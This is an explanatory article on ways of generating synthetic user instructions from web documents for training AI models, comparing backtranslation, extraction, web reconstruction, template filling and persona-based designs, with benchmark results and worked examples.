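# Generating synthetic user instructions from web documents: personas, motivations, faults and filters

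## What is being made, and why

Synthetic user instructions are requests to an AI assistant written by a language model instead of a human user. Developers generate them in large numbers, pair each one with a response, and train assistants on the pairs. One way to make them starts from existing text, usually a web page. A model reads the page, invents a person who might have read it, gives that person a reason to turn to an assistant, and writes the message the person would send. Zhu, Xu and colleagues used this method in *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) to make SynthQuestions, a dataset of one million instructions. They also published their prompts, a few examples and their score tables, which makes the work unusually easy to inspect.

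### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the result a base model. A base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. If someone types "How do I get rust off a bicycle chain?", it may well continue with more questions about bicycles, because lists of questions are common on the web.

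Supervised fine-tuning changes that habit. Developers assemble pairs, each consisting of an instruction $x$ and a response $y$, and continue the training on those. For each pair the training procedure lowers the quantity

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

which is small when the model gives a high probability to every token of the response, given the instruction and the part of the response that comes before. The sum usually runs over the response tokens only, so the model practises answering requests and not writing them. It remains a next-token predictor, but the text it now predicts is a helpful answer.

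A modest amount of fine-tuning data has a large effect. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small base model, on 45,000 conversations between people and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Its score on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers GPT-4 grades out of ten, rose from 3.95 to 6.03.

The quality of the answers matters. Zheng and colleagues trained a second copy on 39,000 conversations in which weaker open models had written the answers, keeping only answers that users had voted for. That copy scored 5.86 on MT-Bench and fell further behind on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge (45.0 against 47.7). They attribute the gap to the answers, which is plausible, though the two training sets also differed in their questions and total length.

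Poor responses are fairly easy to repair, since a developer can keep the question and have a stronger model answer it again. Gaps in the instructions are harder to fix, because the instructions determine what kinds of input the model is trained on. If they cover only homework questions and Python bugs, the model gets no training in planning an elderly parent's care, however good the answers are.

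It is less clear how many instructions this takes. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) published a million real conversations in *WildChat*, but they concede that a small, carefully chosen set might be enough and that so much data may not be necessary. If so, there is less reason to generate millions of instructions, but they still need to be varied, since even a small set has to cover what users ask.

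Many developers add preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of responses to the same instruction, one marked as better. Zhu and colleagues used a form called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. DPO also requires instructions, and they drew 100,000 for it.

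### Why logs of real conversations do not suffice

Companies with popular assistants hold huge logs of real user instructions but seldom release them, and Zheng and colleagues note that running a public service is too expensive for most other organisations. Collecting their own log of a million conversations with 25 models over five months took several thousand hours on high-end graphics processors. Zhao and colleagues collected WildChat by offering free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published, but they had to suspend the GPT-4 half of the service from July to October 2023 because of the budget.

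Privacy is a problem even with consent. WildChat's users clicked through two consent screens, and Zhao and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details, but sensitive data remained. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), researchers later found it and alerted the dataset's creators, who scrubbed the release again. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of personal disclosures to chatbots, suggests that free access without an account may also encourage sensitive or disallowed uses. At least one of two automatic toxicity detectors flagged 10.46% of the user messages in WildChat.

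Real chat logs are also surprisingly repetitive. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) cleaned a later and larger release, WildChat-4.8M. Removing exact copies and everything already in the first release left 1,016,665 English conversations. They then dropped every conversation whose opening message contained a seven-word sequence that occurred more than 100 times in the corpus, which left 247,830. This rule must have removed some sensible requests that happened to use a common phrase. But much of the repetition doesn't come from people chatting. In the same release, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found large numbers of prompts with identical templates for jobs such as translation, which look like program traffic. Zheng and colleagues suspected the same of some clusters in their log.

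The people in the logs are also an unusual sample. WildChat ran on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and its creators expect most of its users came from the IT world. Hicke and Tomlinson compared its conversations with those of about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The table gives the share of conversations on four subjects among users of each service who were active on ten days or fewer.

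| Subject | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

Overall, WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Copilot isn't a neutral baseline either, because simple factual lookups made up about half of its conversations even at the end of the study period, as one might expect of a product attached to a search engine. Still, the differences are large. The public logs also differ from each other, and each seems to record the visitors of one website. Most of the questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M concern coding and software, while Zhao and colleagues put coding at 6.7% of a sample from WildChat.

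Real requests are still useful. SynthQuestions depends on them, because Zhu and colleagues put selected real requests into the prompt of the generator (the model that writes the new instructions) as demonstrations, or examples to imitate. Commercial developers also mix sources. Arcee, for example, combined human-written prompts with synthetic instructions from stronger models for part of its fine-tuning data, then filtered the result (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026).

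### One record, field by field

Zhu and colleagues print the following record as a random sample from their pipeline. The wording is condensed except inside quotation marks. Fine needle aspiration draws cells from a lump through a thin needle, and multiplex PCR copies several stretches of DNA in a single reaction.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Document | The title and abstract of a medical paper on detecting several mutations at once in thyroid samples. Nodules are common, 95% of them are harmless, and the most reliable test is fine needle aspiration. |
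| User | "A medical researcher" |
| Motivation | The researcher is building a diagnostic tool for thyroid cancer, has read about the limits of current tests, takes an interest in multiplex PCR, and has samples to work with. |
| Instruction | "How can I design a diagnostic tool that uses multiplex PCR" to find several mutations at once in such samples, and that overcomes the limits of fine needle aspiration, which has "a high false negative rate" in telling malignant from benign follicular growths? |

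The seed document is the existing text the generator starts from, and it supplies the background knowledge in the request. The user field holds a short description of the imagined sender, which other work calls a persona. The motivation is why this person wants an assistant to do the task. An interest in thyroid nodules would explain why somebody read the abstract, but not why they asked for help. The instruction is the message itself, and it is the only field that goes into the training pair. The other three are used to produce it.

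Zhu and colleagues use "grounding" to mean tying a request to a document, a user and a reason. The idea is that requests come from someone who knows something and wants something. A document supplies only the knowledge, so a model given nothing else will tend to write questions about the text, such as what share of nodules are benign. Adding a person with a purpose should produce requests that the text alone would not suggest. Someone waiting for a biopsy result might read the same abstract and ask what happens if the result is unclear. The manager of a small laboratory might ask whether the method would save money.

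The thyroid record supports this only in part. The researcher asks for a design, which is far from a comprehension question. But the seed document, *Multiplex PCR approach to simultaneously identify several mutations* (Vuttariello, Borra and colleagues, 2017), already presents two multiplex PCR tests that together identify 15 point mutations, so the imagined researcher is asking an assistant to redo the work in the paper they have just read. The instruction also leaves out the samples mentioned in the motivation, which would have made the request more specific.

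The generated instruction also assumes a high false negative rate, which is wrong or at least unsupported. Vuttariello and colleagues write that telling malignant from benign follicular growths "remains difficult", and they report many indeterminate results, but they don't give a high false negative rate. The nearest figure in the paper is that 1 to 3% of the nodules the needle test labels benign later prove malignant. That figure is not high, and it measures the share of benign results that are wrong, not the share of cancers missed. The generator seems to have turned the reported difficulty into a claim about error rates. A model trained on a response that accepts this premise gets practice in accepting it.

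### The order of work

Nobody can read a million instructions, so a model judge, a language model that scores or labels generated data according to written criteria, does most of the checking. Zhu and colleagues had one answer seven yes-or-no questions about each instruction, such as whether it asks for a specific output and whether it relates to real-world applications, with one point for each yes. Among the known biases of judges, Suh and colleagues mention a preference for long answers and a preference for the judge's own output.

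Most projects of this kind go through the same steps, though some of them repeat or merge a few:

1. **Documents.** Choose the seed documents, along with any real requests that will serve as demonstrations.
2. **Fields.** Have the generator write a persona, a motivation and an instruction for each document.
3. **Checks.** Remove faulty and repetitive instructions.
4. **Responses.** Have a capable model answer the instructions that remain.
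5. **Training.** Fine-tune a model on the pairs, with preference training afterwards if desired.
6. **Testing.** Compare the trained model with models that had other data.

### Useful or lifelike

People judge synthetic instructions by their usefulness and their realism, which often don't go together. Usefulness is how much training on the instructions improves a model as an assistant. Realism is how closely the instructions resemble what real users send, individually or as a set.

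Real requests are often vague. WildChat contains "make a ceer model paragraph" and a message that reads, in full, "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975". Zhao and colleagues observe that such users often need more than one exchange to get what they wanted. Zhu and colleagues wanted a different kind of request for their demonstrations. They pooled 1.92 million conversations from seven public datasets, and cleaning and deduplication left 690,000. They kept only the roughly 29,000 whose opening request received all seven of the judge's points, about 4%, so their selection badly misrepresents what people ask.

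It nevertheless made good training data. A Llama 3 8B model trained on the 29,000 scored 16.77 on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. The same base model scored 14.62 after training on WildChat, a far larger set. Both scores are corrected for answer length. Better answers may account for some of the gain, because Zhu and colleagues had replaced the original responses with new ones. Still, the result shows that a set can be quite unlike ordinary traffic and train a model well.

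Suh and colleagues found a counterexample. They trained assistants through simulated conversations, changing only the model that played the user, and had 283 people compare the results. When the user was an ordinary chat model told to act as one, the trained assistant won 51% of comparisons against its untrained starting point, which is no detectable improvement. When the user was a more lifelike model, fine-tuned on real WildChat messages, the trained assistant won 58%. The result may not carry over to single requests, because this was reinforcement learning over whole conversations, where a user's later replies matter as much as the opening message.

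The conflict matters when a developer decides what to filter out. Vague requests look like faults to a developer who wants clean question-and-answer pairs, but a dataset for training an assistant to cope with vague people may need more of them.

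## Choosing a route from document to instruction

A web page can be used in several ways to make a training pair. Some developers use it as the answer and have a model guess the question. Others extract questions that the page already contains, or put the whole page into the request as text to work on. In SynthQuestions, the page is only something the imagined user has read. The choice affects which pages are useful and what kinds of requests result, and it determines whether the facts in the answer come from the page or from a model's memory.

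### The page as the answer

Researchers in machine translation have long used backtranslation. When they have plenty of text in the target language but few translated pairs, they have a model translate the text into the source language and train on the resulting pairs. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, applied the idea to instructions. The web is full of text that might answer an instruction, so they treated a passage as the response $y$ and had a model generate the instruction $x$.

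To get such a model, they fine-tuned LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written pairs with each pair reversed, so that it learned $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of an instruction given its response. They split web pages into passages at the HTML headings and generated an instruction for each of 502,133 passages. A model trained on the same 3,200 pairs then checked the results for quality and kept 41,821. They named the resulting assistant Humpback.

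As Li and colleagues state, the method assumes that some web text would make an ideal answer to a request and that a model can guess that request. The first assumption is shakier, since most pages exist to sell, report or entertain. A request that fits such a page has to describe it in detail, which may be why the unchecked instructions averaged 352 characters, compared with 148 in the human-written pairs. Training on unchecked pairs brought no improvement, however many the researchers added. The method was attractive at the time because people had already written the answers, so it didn't need a stronger model to write them. That advantage matters less now that capable open models are easy to get.

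A year later Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, kept the guessed instruction but had Llama-2-70B-chat write a better answer from the instruction and the original web text. They also switched to Dolma, a free corpus of cleaned documents, because Humpback's source required payment and hand-made rules for parsing HTML. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred a fine-tuned Llama 2 70B to text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

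| Answers in the training pairs | Pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web text as found, filtered | 51,200 | 87.42% |
| Rewritten from the web text, unfiltered | 51,200 | 90.52% |
| Rewritten from the web text, filtered | 51,200 | 91.74% |
| Rewritten from the web text, filtered | 25,600 | 90.22% |
| Written by the same model without the web text | 25,600 | 87.58% |

Rewriting the answers helped more than filtering out bad pairs. The bottom two rows use the same instructions, so the web text must have contributed something that the model would not have written unaided. MAUVE, a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1, supports this. Two samples of the model's unaided answers scored 0.960 against each other, while unaided and rewritten answers scored 0.340. The advantage over other data is less certain. With the smaller Llama 2 7B, the best version effectively tied with Open Orca, a set of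 GPT-4 answers to older academic tasks, scoring 74.38% to Open Orca's 74.20%.

### Questions already on the page

Extraction avoids guessing the instruction by finding pages that already contain questions with answers. For *MAmmoTH2*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) collected 100,000 exam problems from educational sites and trained a small classifier to recognise similar pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. GPT-3.5 then picked out promising sites, a retrained classifier searched again, and GPT-4 filtered the sites once more, leaving 18 million pages.

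An open model then copied out any question-answer pairs, or returned nothing if it found none. Only 30% of the pages contained a usable pair. They yielded about 5 million pairs, many with no explanation of how to reach the answer. Two models cleaned up the text and filled in missing reasoning. The final dataset, WebInstruct, has 10 million pairs, presumably because each model produced its own version of most pairs.

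Training on WebInstruct worked very well for maths. It raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 11.2% to 36.7%. Llama 3 8B reached 35.8% after training on WebInstruct and 22.71% after training on SynthQuestions, but WebInstruct is ten times larger.

Extracted questions leave out most kinds of request that people make of an assistant, because the classifier used to find them was trained on quizzes and so finds more quizzes. An examiner already knows the answer and is testing whether the student does, whereas someone who turns to an assistant usually doesn't know the answer and often isn't sure what to ask. Extracted questions do resemble the homework that students paste in.

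### The page as text to rework

Both backtranslation and extraction need a particular kind of page. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*, wanted a design that could take nearly anything. A model first infers a profile of the page's author, in at most 30 words. The page then goes down one of two branches:

- **Web as Instruction** (two thirds of the data). The model writes a request to rework the page, for instance to a given length or format. The request and the page together form the instruction, and a model carries it out.
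- **Web as Response** (one third). The model guesses a request that the page would answer, as in backtranslation. It answers from its own knowledge, then improves that answer with the page in view.

In both branches, about half the requests concern only part of the page.

The rewriting branch can use almost any document, even a badly written one, since people often want help with bad text. The drawback is a lack of range, because two thirds of the dataset consists of pasted text and a task to perform on it.

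Jiang and colleagues instruct the model to make every request fit the author's profile, which causes a problem in the other branch. Authors do ask for help rewriting their own drafts, but someone who wrote a page on descaling kettles has no need to ask how to descale one.

Training on both kinds of request worked better than training on either alone. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on rewriting requests alone and got 29.15 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 58.79 on MMLU, the knowledge test. Question-like requests alone gave 33.41 and 52.68, and the two-to-one mixture gave 34.17 and 61.15. Removing the author profile had a much smaller effect, lowering the average over three tests of instruction following from 28.41 to 28.31. Generating 100,000 pairs with GPT-4o-mini cost an estimated $38.57, so cost is unlikely to determine the choice of design at this scale.

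Jiang and colleagues also reproduced the older designs using the same web pages and model, Llama 3 70B. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 100,000 pairs from each design. IFEval checks by rule whether a response obeys explicit constraints such as a word limit.

| Design | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 3.43 | 18.99 |
| Backtranslation | 5.24 | 26.85 |
| Web Reconstruction | 25.33 | 41.40 |
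| Magpie (no web pages) | 23.62 | 33.83 |

The test put the older designs at a disadvantage, so the gaps are less decisive than they look. Extraction ran on a general mix of pages, apparently without the search for exam-like sites that it depends on. Backtranslation uses web text as its answers, whereas Web Reconstruction uses answers written by a chat model, which a GPT-4 judge will tend to rate higher. Magpie uses no documents, only a chat model that fills in the empty frame of a user's message, yet it came within two points of Web Reconstruction on AlpacaEval. So much of the difference between the designs probably comes from who wrote the answers. The pages may matter more for following constraints, where Web Reconstruction led Magpie by over seven points.

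### Real questions with new contents

Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, started from what people have really asked. They gathered about 21.5 million queries from chat logs, search engines, forums and other collections. A small model replaced the specifics with labelled gaps, so that a question about two particular things becomes a request to compare "entity A" with "entity B". After filtering, they had about 18 million templates. The rest of the process has three steps:

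1. **Matching.** For every template, a model describes the kind of document that could fill the gaps and answer the question. An embedding model turns these descriptions and the documents into vectors, lists of numbers that lie close together when the texts suit each other. Templates above a similarity threshold become candidates.
2. **Filling.** A model with 3 billion parameters fills the gaps from the document and assembles an answer. At least 80% of the answer must be text copied from the page.
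3. **Judging.** Another small model scores each pair out of five, and only pairs with a four or five stay.

Long pages complicate the matching. One vector for a whole page blurs its different subjects together, so Patel and colleagues add five local vectors, each a weighted average over the page's tokens. In the $k$-th local vector, the token at position $t$ has a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t-c_k}{0.05\,T}\right)^2\right), \qquad c_k = \frac{k}{6}\,T$$

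where $T$ is the number of tokens on the page. The five centres $c_k$ are evenly spaced, and nearly all the weight falls within a tenth of the page's length on either side of each centre. This seems to work as intended. The position of the answer on the page correlates at 0.99 with the position of the vector that found the template.

Unlike the other designs, FineInstructions, by Patel and colleagues, is meant to replace ordinary web text in pre-training models from scratch. It generated about 1.08 billion instructions from one corpus. After training on 300 billion tokens of such instruction-answer pairs, a model with 1.8 billion parameters scored 33.0% on MixEval, a blend of academic tests. The same amount of raw text gave 24.0%, and adding reading-comprehension questions to each document gave 27.1%. On AlpacaEval's open-ended requests, a judge preferred the FineInstructions model to the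 raw-text model 63.6% of the time and to the reading-comprehension model 76.1% of the time.

Some of the lead over raw text must come from format, since the raw-text model had little training in answering requests. The comparison with reading-comprehension data is fairer, and it suggests questions modelled on real users' queries teach something that comprehension questions don't. But these comparisons stop before the fine-tuning that developers normally do before releasing a model, and the lead might shrink at that stage.

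Templates often fit documents badly. One published instruction is a request for guidelines for a medical note that will help a physician review "the clinical investigation of a medical issue related to patient care". All the template's blanks are filled, but nobody would write the result. In another example, someone with diabetes defends their flossing habits on a mailing list. The template turns this into "what effects does diabetes have?", and the answer covers little beyond teeth and gums. Training on that pair encourages a model to answer a broad question with whatever one page happened to mention.

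The mix of sources also changes between the original queries and the finished instructions. Stack Exchange, a network of mostly technical forums, supplied 10.6 million of the original queries, but its templates account for at most 1% of the instructions. GooAQ, a collection of search-engine questions, supplied 3 million, and its templates account for about half. Long technical questions probably suit very few pages, and Patel and colleagues report trouble matching and filling complex templates. By their fitted curve, ten times as many documents bring only about 1.7 times as many distinct templates into use.

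### A person drawn from the page

The remaining designs use the page to suggest a person. The best-known early example is Persona Hub, which Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) described in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*. They had a model read web text and name someone likely to read, write, like or dislike it. Some people leave few traces online, so the model also listed people close to each persona. For example, it could get from a paediatric nurse to a chronically ill child. After repeating this for six rounds and removing near-duplicates, they had 1,015,863,523 descriptions, most a sentence or two long.

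To produce an instruction, they give a model one persona and have it guess what that person might ask. With $d$ for the document and $u$ for the user, the two steps are

$$u \sim p(u \mid d), \qquad x \sim p(x \mid u)$$

Persona Hub's second step writes the request without using the document. This makes the method very flexible, because a page only has to hint at a person, and the same persona can also inspire a maths problem or a game character. But the generator can draw only on the persona description and its own associations with such people, so the requests tend to be about the persona's job. In one published example, a driver for a moving company wants step-by-step instructions for moving a grand piano out of a third-floor flat. A professional mover is more likely to want help with an invoice or a complaint.

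Ge and colleagues found that including a few real WildChat requests in the prompt, each with an inferred persona, made the generated instructions more like real requests, but they give no figure for this. Their main training experiment used maths problems, so it offers little evidence about these instructions.

Zhu and colleagues keep the document for both steps and add a motivation $m$. Leaving out the demonstrations, their formulas amount to

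$$(u, m) \sim p(u, m \mid d), \qquad x \sim p(x \mid d, u, m)$$

The generator can therefore use a figure or a technical term from the page in the request, as it did with the needle test in the thyroid example. Most web pages can be used, because the page doesn't have to contain the answer and only has to be something a person could read and then want help with.

That freedom creates the design's main problems. The page may not help answer the request, so a model has to supply the facts. The generator also produces a person, a reason and a request in turn, and at each step it can drift off the subject or drop a detail that the answer depends on.

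### Asker, author or answerer

"Persona" refers to different people in different papers. In SynthQuestions it is the person asking, and in Web Reconstruction it is the author of the page. In Persona Hub it can be a reader or a writer. In *HSS-Synth* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) it is the one who is to write the answer.

One set of training data covers 14 fields in the humanities and social sciences, broadly defined, from philosophy and law to sports. A model reads a cleaned-up document and writes an instruction that should reproduce it, including its genre, length, main points and narrative voice. In the same step, the model invents a persona with a stance and a tone, and addresses it in the second person. An instruction might begin "You are a labour historian who distrusts official statistics". The persona is a role for the assistant to play and doesn't describe the user who would send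 such a message.

Suppose a developer wants more varied users, downloads a large set of personas and puts "You are" in front of each one. The answers will vary in style, but the requests may be no more varied than before.

Peng and colleagues then test whether each instruction matches its document. A model answers the instruction without seeing the document, and a judge compares the answer with the document. The researchers discard the pair if the two disagree on the main content. This check is sensible when the document is supposed to be the answer, but in a persona-and-motivation dataset it would remove many of the good requests, because the page often doesn't answer them.

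Finally, a model writes the training answer with the document in view. Averaged over eight groups of benchmarks, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 57.84 when trained on answers written with the document and 55.22 when trained on answers written without it. It scored 37.57 when trained on data from an older form of backtranslation without personas, which used the same documents and generator. The new version added more detailed requirements as well as a persona, so the improvement over the older form can't be attributed to the persona alone.

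Three of these projects gave the document to the model that wrote the answers, and all three saw better results. Nguyen and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues (on AlpacaEval 2.0), and Peng and colleagues each gained 2.6 points. The matching numbers are a coincidence because the scales differ. Developers who use personas and motivations could also give the answering model the document, although the benefit would probably be smaller when the user's question goes beyond the page.

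### One notice, four requests

Differences between the designs are easier to see on a single document. Here is an invented notice:

> Last year the village hall replaced its oil boiler with a heat pump. The pump warms the building slowly, so we now keep the hall at 16°C all week instead of heating it from cold before each booking. Heating cost £2,300, down from £3,100. Please leave the thermostat alone. The dance class finds the hall too warm and the lunch club finds it too cold, and we can't please both.

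Extraction would return nothing, because the notice contains no question. The requests below are also invented, and follow the method of each design.

| Design | Request | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Backtranslation | "Write a notice for users of a village hall about its new heat pump. Explain why the hall stays at 16°C all week, compare the heating costs and tell people to leave the thermostat alone." | The notice itself |
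| Web Reconstruction | "Cut this down to a sign for the wall by the thermostat. Under 30 words, with 'don't touch' first." The notice follows. | A model's reworking of the notice |
| Persona Hub | "What grants can a small charity get to make its building more energy efficient?" | A model's knowledge |
| Persona and motivation | "The oil boiler in our church has died and we only use the building for three hours on a Sunday. A hall near us got a heat pump but has to keep it on all week. Would one make any sense for us?" | A model's knowledge, plus one detail from the notice |

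The backtranslated request is plausible, but it has to list most of the notice's contents for the notice to be a good answer. HSS-Synth would produce a similar request opening with "You are the treasurer of a village hall". The request for a sign is probably the most lifelike of the four, and it is the closest to what the notice's author would want.

From this notice, Persona Hub might produce the persona "a volunteer who manages a village hall and worries about its energy bills". The question about grants suits that person well, but it contains none of the notice's specific details and could equally have come from a page about a scout hut or a food bank.

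The church request depends on one fact in the notice, that the pump heats slowly, and concerns a building where slow heating matters more. It is the hardest of the four to answer well because the sender doesn't say how big the church is or how well it holds heat.

### Matching the design to the need

No published comparison shows which design produces the best requests, because the datasets also differ in the source of their answers. Peng and colleagues trained the same base model on up to 230,000 pairs from each of many datasets. The average benchmark score was 57.84 with their own data, 55.49 with the GPT-4o-mini version of Web Reconstruction, 53.36 with SynthQuestions and 51.66 with WildChat. But SynthQuestions and HSS-Synth were made with models other than GPT-4o-mini, and Peng and colleagues' data came first on benchmarks they chose themselves.

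It makes sense to choose a route based on the kind of request the assistant needs to practise. Developers can also combine routes. When Jiang and colleagues mixed Web Reconstruction half and half with instructions from older datasets, keeping the total at 100,000 pairs, the mixture beat either source alone on their average instruction-following score.

| Need | Design | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written by people, with no stronger model available | Backtranslation | Most pages don't answer any natural request |
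| Answers in an assistant's style that draw on web text | Back-and-forth translation | Requests stay within what the page covers |
| Reasoning in maths and science | Extraction | Exam questions crowd out other requests |
| Editing, summarising and reformatting pasted text | Web Reconstruction | A narrow range of tasks, and authors who ask what they already know |
| Billions of pairs modelled on real queries | FineInstructions | Clumsy wording, and a bias towards simple search questions |
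| Many kinds of user, with no need for facts from the page | Persona Hub | Requests that follow from a job title |
| Users with a situation and a purpose of their own | Persona and motivation | Drift from the subject, missing details and unsupported answers |
| Essays and other long writing in a particular voice | HSS-Synth | Variety in the answers more than in the users |

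## Selecting the seed documents and the example requests

The persona-and-motivation design needs documents for the generator to start from and real requests for it to imitate. The documents largely determine what the instructions are about, and the example requests influence how the instructions are phrased and how much they ask for.

### The document mixture

Zhu and colleagues took most of their documents from FineWeb, a large public collection of cleaned web pages. They added mathematics and code from the Pile and MathPile to strengthen reasoning. They don't state the proportions.

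To measure the effect of the added sources, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 100,000 instructions from the full mixture and on 100,000 generated from FineWeb alone. Without the added sources, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, fell from 58.30% to 50.34%. The AlpacaEval 2.0 score changed only from 15.63 to 15.50, well within that benchmark's margin of error, so a developer who checked only AlpacaEval would have missed the benefit of adding sources to ordinary web pages.

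Web Reconstruction used a mixture of 70% general pages, 15% maths and 15% code. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues began with general pages alone and added one subject at a time, always in equal parts.

| Documents, in equal parts | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MATH | HumanEval | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General pages only | 34.40 | 22.52 | 44.78 | 44.94 |
| With maths | 34.25 | 28.09 | 48.23 | 46.59 |
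| With maths and code | 34.59 | 27.10 | 51.39 | 46.83 |
| With maths, code and medicine | 32.75 | 26.22 | 49.68 | 49.98 |
| With maths, code, medicine and finance | 33.03 | 25.38 | 48.17 | 45.64 |

Adding pages on a subject raised the score on that subject's test, and the maths pages also helped with code. But later additions diluted earlier ones, presumably because the total number of instructions stayed the same. After the finance pages were added, the medical score was lower than it had been before the medical pages were added. So it makes sense to add a specialist source only if the assistant needs that subject, and to test each subject separately.

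### Which pages are worth using

An obvious next step is to keep only the best pages. But the quality of a page is a poor guide to the quality of what a model generates from it, as Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not All Documents Are What You Need for Extracting Instruction Tuning Data*. They worked with extraction, where running a large model over every page is expensive, and tried to predict which pages would repay the cost:

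1. They extracted question-answer pairs from a random 5% of the documents. With these they trained an embedding model to place documents close together if they yield similar questions.
2. They sorted all the documents into 1,000 clusters.
3. They repeatedly picked a cluster, extracted pairs from a few of its documents, and measured how closely the pairs resembled a reference set of the problems they wanted.

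At each round they picked the cluster $j$ with the highest value of

$$s_j + \alpha \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{n_j}}$$

where $s_j$ is the cluster's resemblance to the reference set so far, $n_j$ is the number of times they have drawn on it, and $N$ is the total number of draws. The first term favours clusters that have done well and the second favours clusters they have hardly tried. The weight $\alpha$ shrinks as $N$ grows, so the search explores less over time.

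A fully fine-tuned Llama 8B model scored 73.01% on GSM8K when it trained on pairs from 5% of about 1.46 million maths documents, compared with 70.28% when it trained on pairs from all of them. When the researchers skipped the first step and clustered the documents by ordinary similarity, the model scored 69.73%. This supports their claim that similar documents don't necessarily produce similar questions.

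The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the reference set was GSM8K's own training problems. On the harder MATH problems, the same 5% of the collection gave 35.10%, while the full collection gave 40.02%. The selected documents beat the full collection there only when the researchers used 20% of it (41.40%). Choosing documents to match a reference set produces more material like that set, and possibly less of everything else.

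Poor pages can still be useful. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had a small model rewrite FineWeb pages as tutorials, then trained new models on half rewritten and half original text. A classifier had rated the pages for educational value. Mixing rewrites of low-rated pages with highly rated originals gave an average benchmark score of 12.99, compared with 11.82 for highly rated originals alone. Mixing the same rewrites with low-rated originals gave only 9.63. These results are from pre-training and may not carry over to fine-tuning on requests. Educational value is also a questionable measure for choosing seed documents, because a rambling complaint about a letting agent teaches very little but could prompt an excellent request.

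*Neurograf v1* (2026), which presents a family of Romanian language models, takes only topics from Romanian web pages and has a model expand them into instructions. The developers examined about 500,000 candidate topics. They wanted to keep the data close to what Romanians write about online, and did not rely on the pages for verified facts. Web topics didn't produce enough of some kinds of task, so the developers generated those without a seed. A persona-and-motivation dataset is likely to have similar gaps, since some common requests, such as jokes or small talk, have little to do with anything a person has just read.

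### Advertisements, fragments and personal posts

A page makes a poor seed if it gives nobody a reason to ask for help, or if it suggests a request but lacks the details the request would need. *Organize the Web* (2025), a scheme for classifying web pages, has some labels that help find such pages. Its formats include spam and advertisements, product pages, truncated pages and personal blogs. The few records that Zhu and colleagues print include several of these formats.

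One seed is an advertisement for a home-care company in Connecticut. It breaks off at "This basic package includes:", so it doesn't list the services, and it gives no prices. The generated instruction still asks for a customised version of the package with a cost-benefit analysis. Even a complete advertisement tends to contain more praise than facts. It also makes the generator more likely to write about one company, which the answering model may have no information about.

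Another seed is a two-sentence fragment that looks like a reply from a programming forum, without the question. It explains how to fade between two images using a "storyboard" but doesn't name the software framework. The generator made the user a mobile app developer who asks for code, also without naming a framework.

A third is a note from someone thanking new colleagues for a warm welcome. The writer is happy and has no problem to solve, so the generator produced a stock question about building a collaborative team culture. Some personal posts should be kept, however. A post about a dispute with a landlord, for example, gives the generator a real situation, with the kind of awkward detail that reference pages lack.

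Filtering by format alone is therefore too crude. Letting the generator reject a page would help, but Zhu and colleagues' prompt tells it to write a request for every document. In FineInstructions, by contrast, Patel and colleagues trained the model that fills in templates to return nothing when a template doesn't suit the page. About 5% of its training examples were mismatches of this kind.

### From 1.92 million conversations to 29,000 requests

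The demonstrations in SynthQuestions come from the 29,000 selected real requests, which Zhu and colleagues call RealQuestions. They started with 1.92 million conversations from Chatbot Arena Conversations, Databricks Dolly, LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAssistant, ShareGPT, UltraChat and WildChat. They dropped incomplete and non-English conversations. They also dropped requests similar to those in AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena Hard, the two judged benchmarks they planned to use, so that the test questions wouldn't leak into the training data.

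Then they removed near-duplicates. A model turned each request into an embedding, and they compared embeddings $a$ and $b$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Requests with a similarity above 0.85 were grouped into clusters. One request from each cluster was kept, along with every request that belonged to no cluster, which left 690,000 conversations. Llama 3 70B Instruct then scored their opening messages, and only those with full marks were kept.

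Removing near-duplicates makes the example requests more varied, but they no longer show the generator which requests are common. If 4,000 people ask for much the same cover letter and one person asks about repairing a harmonium, one request of each kind remains. Using only opening messages also loses information, because people often reveal what they really wanted in their second or third message.

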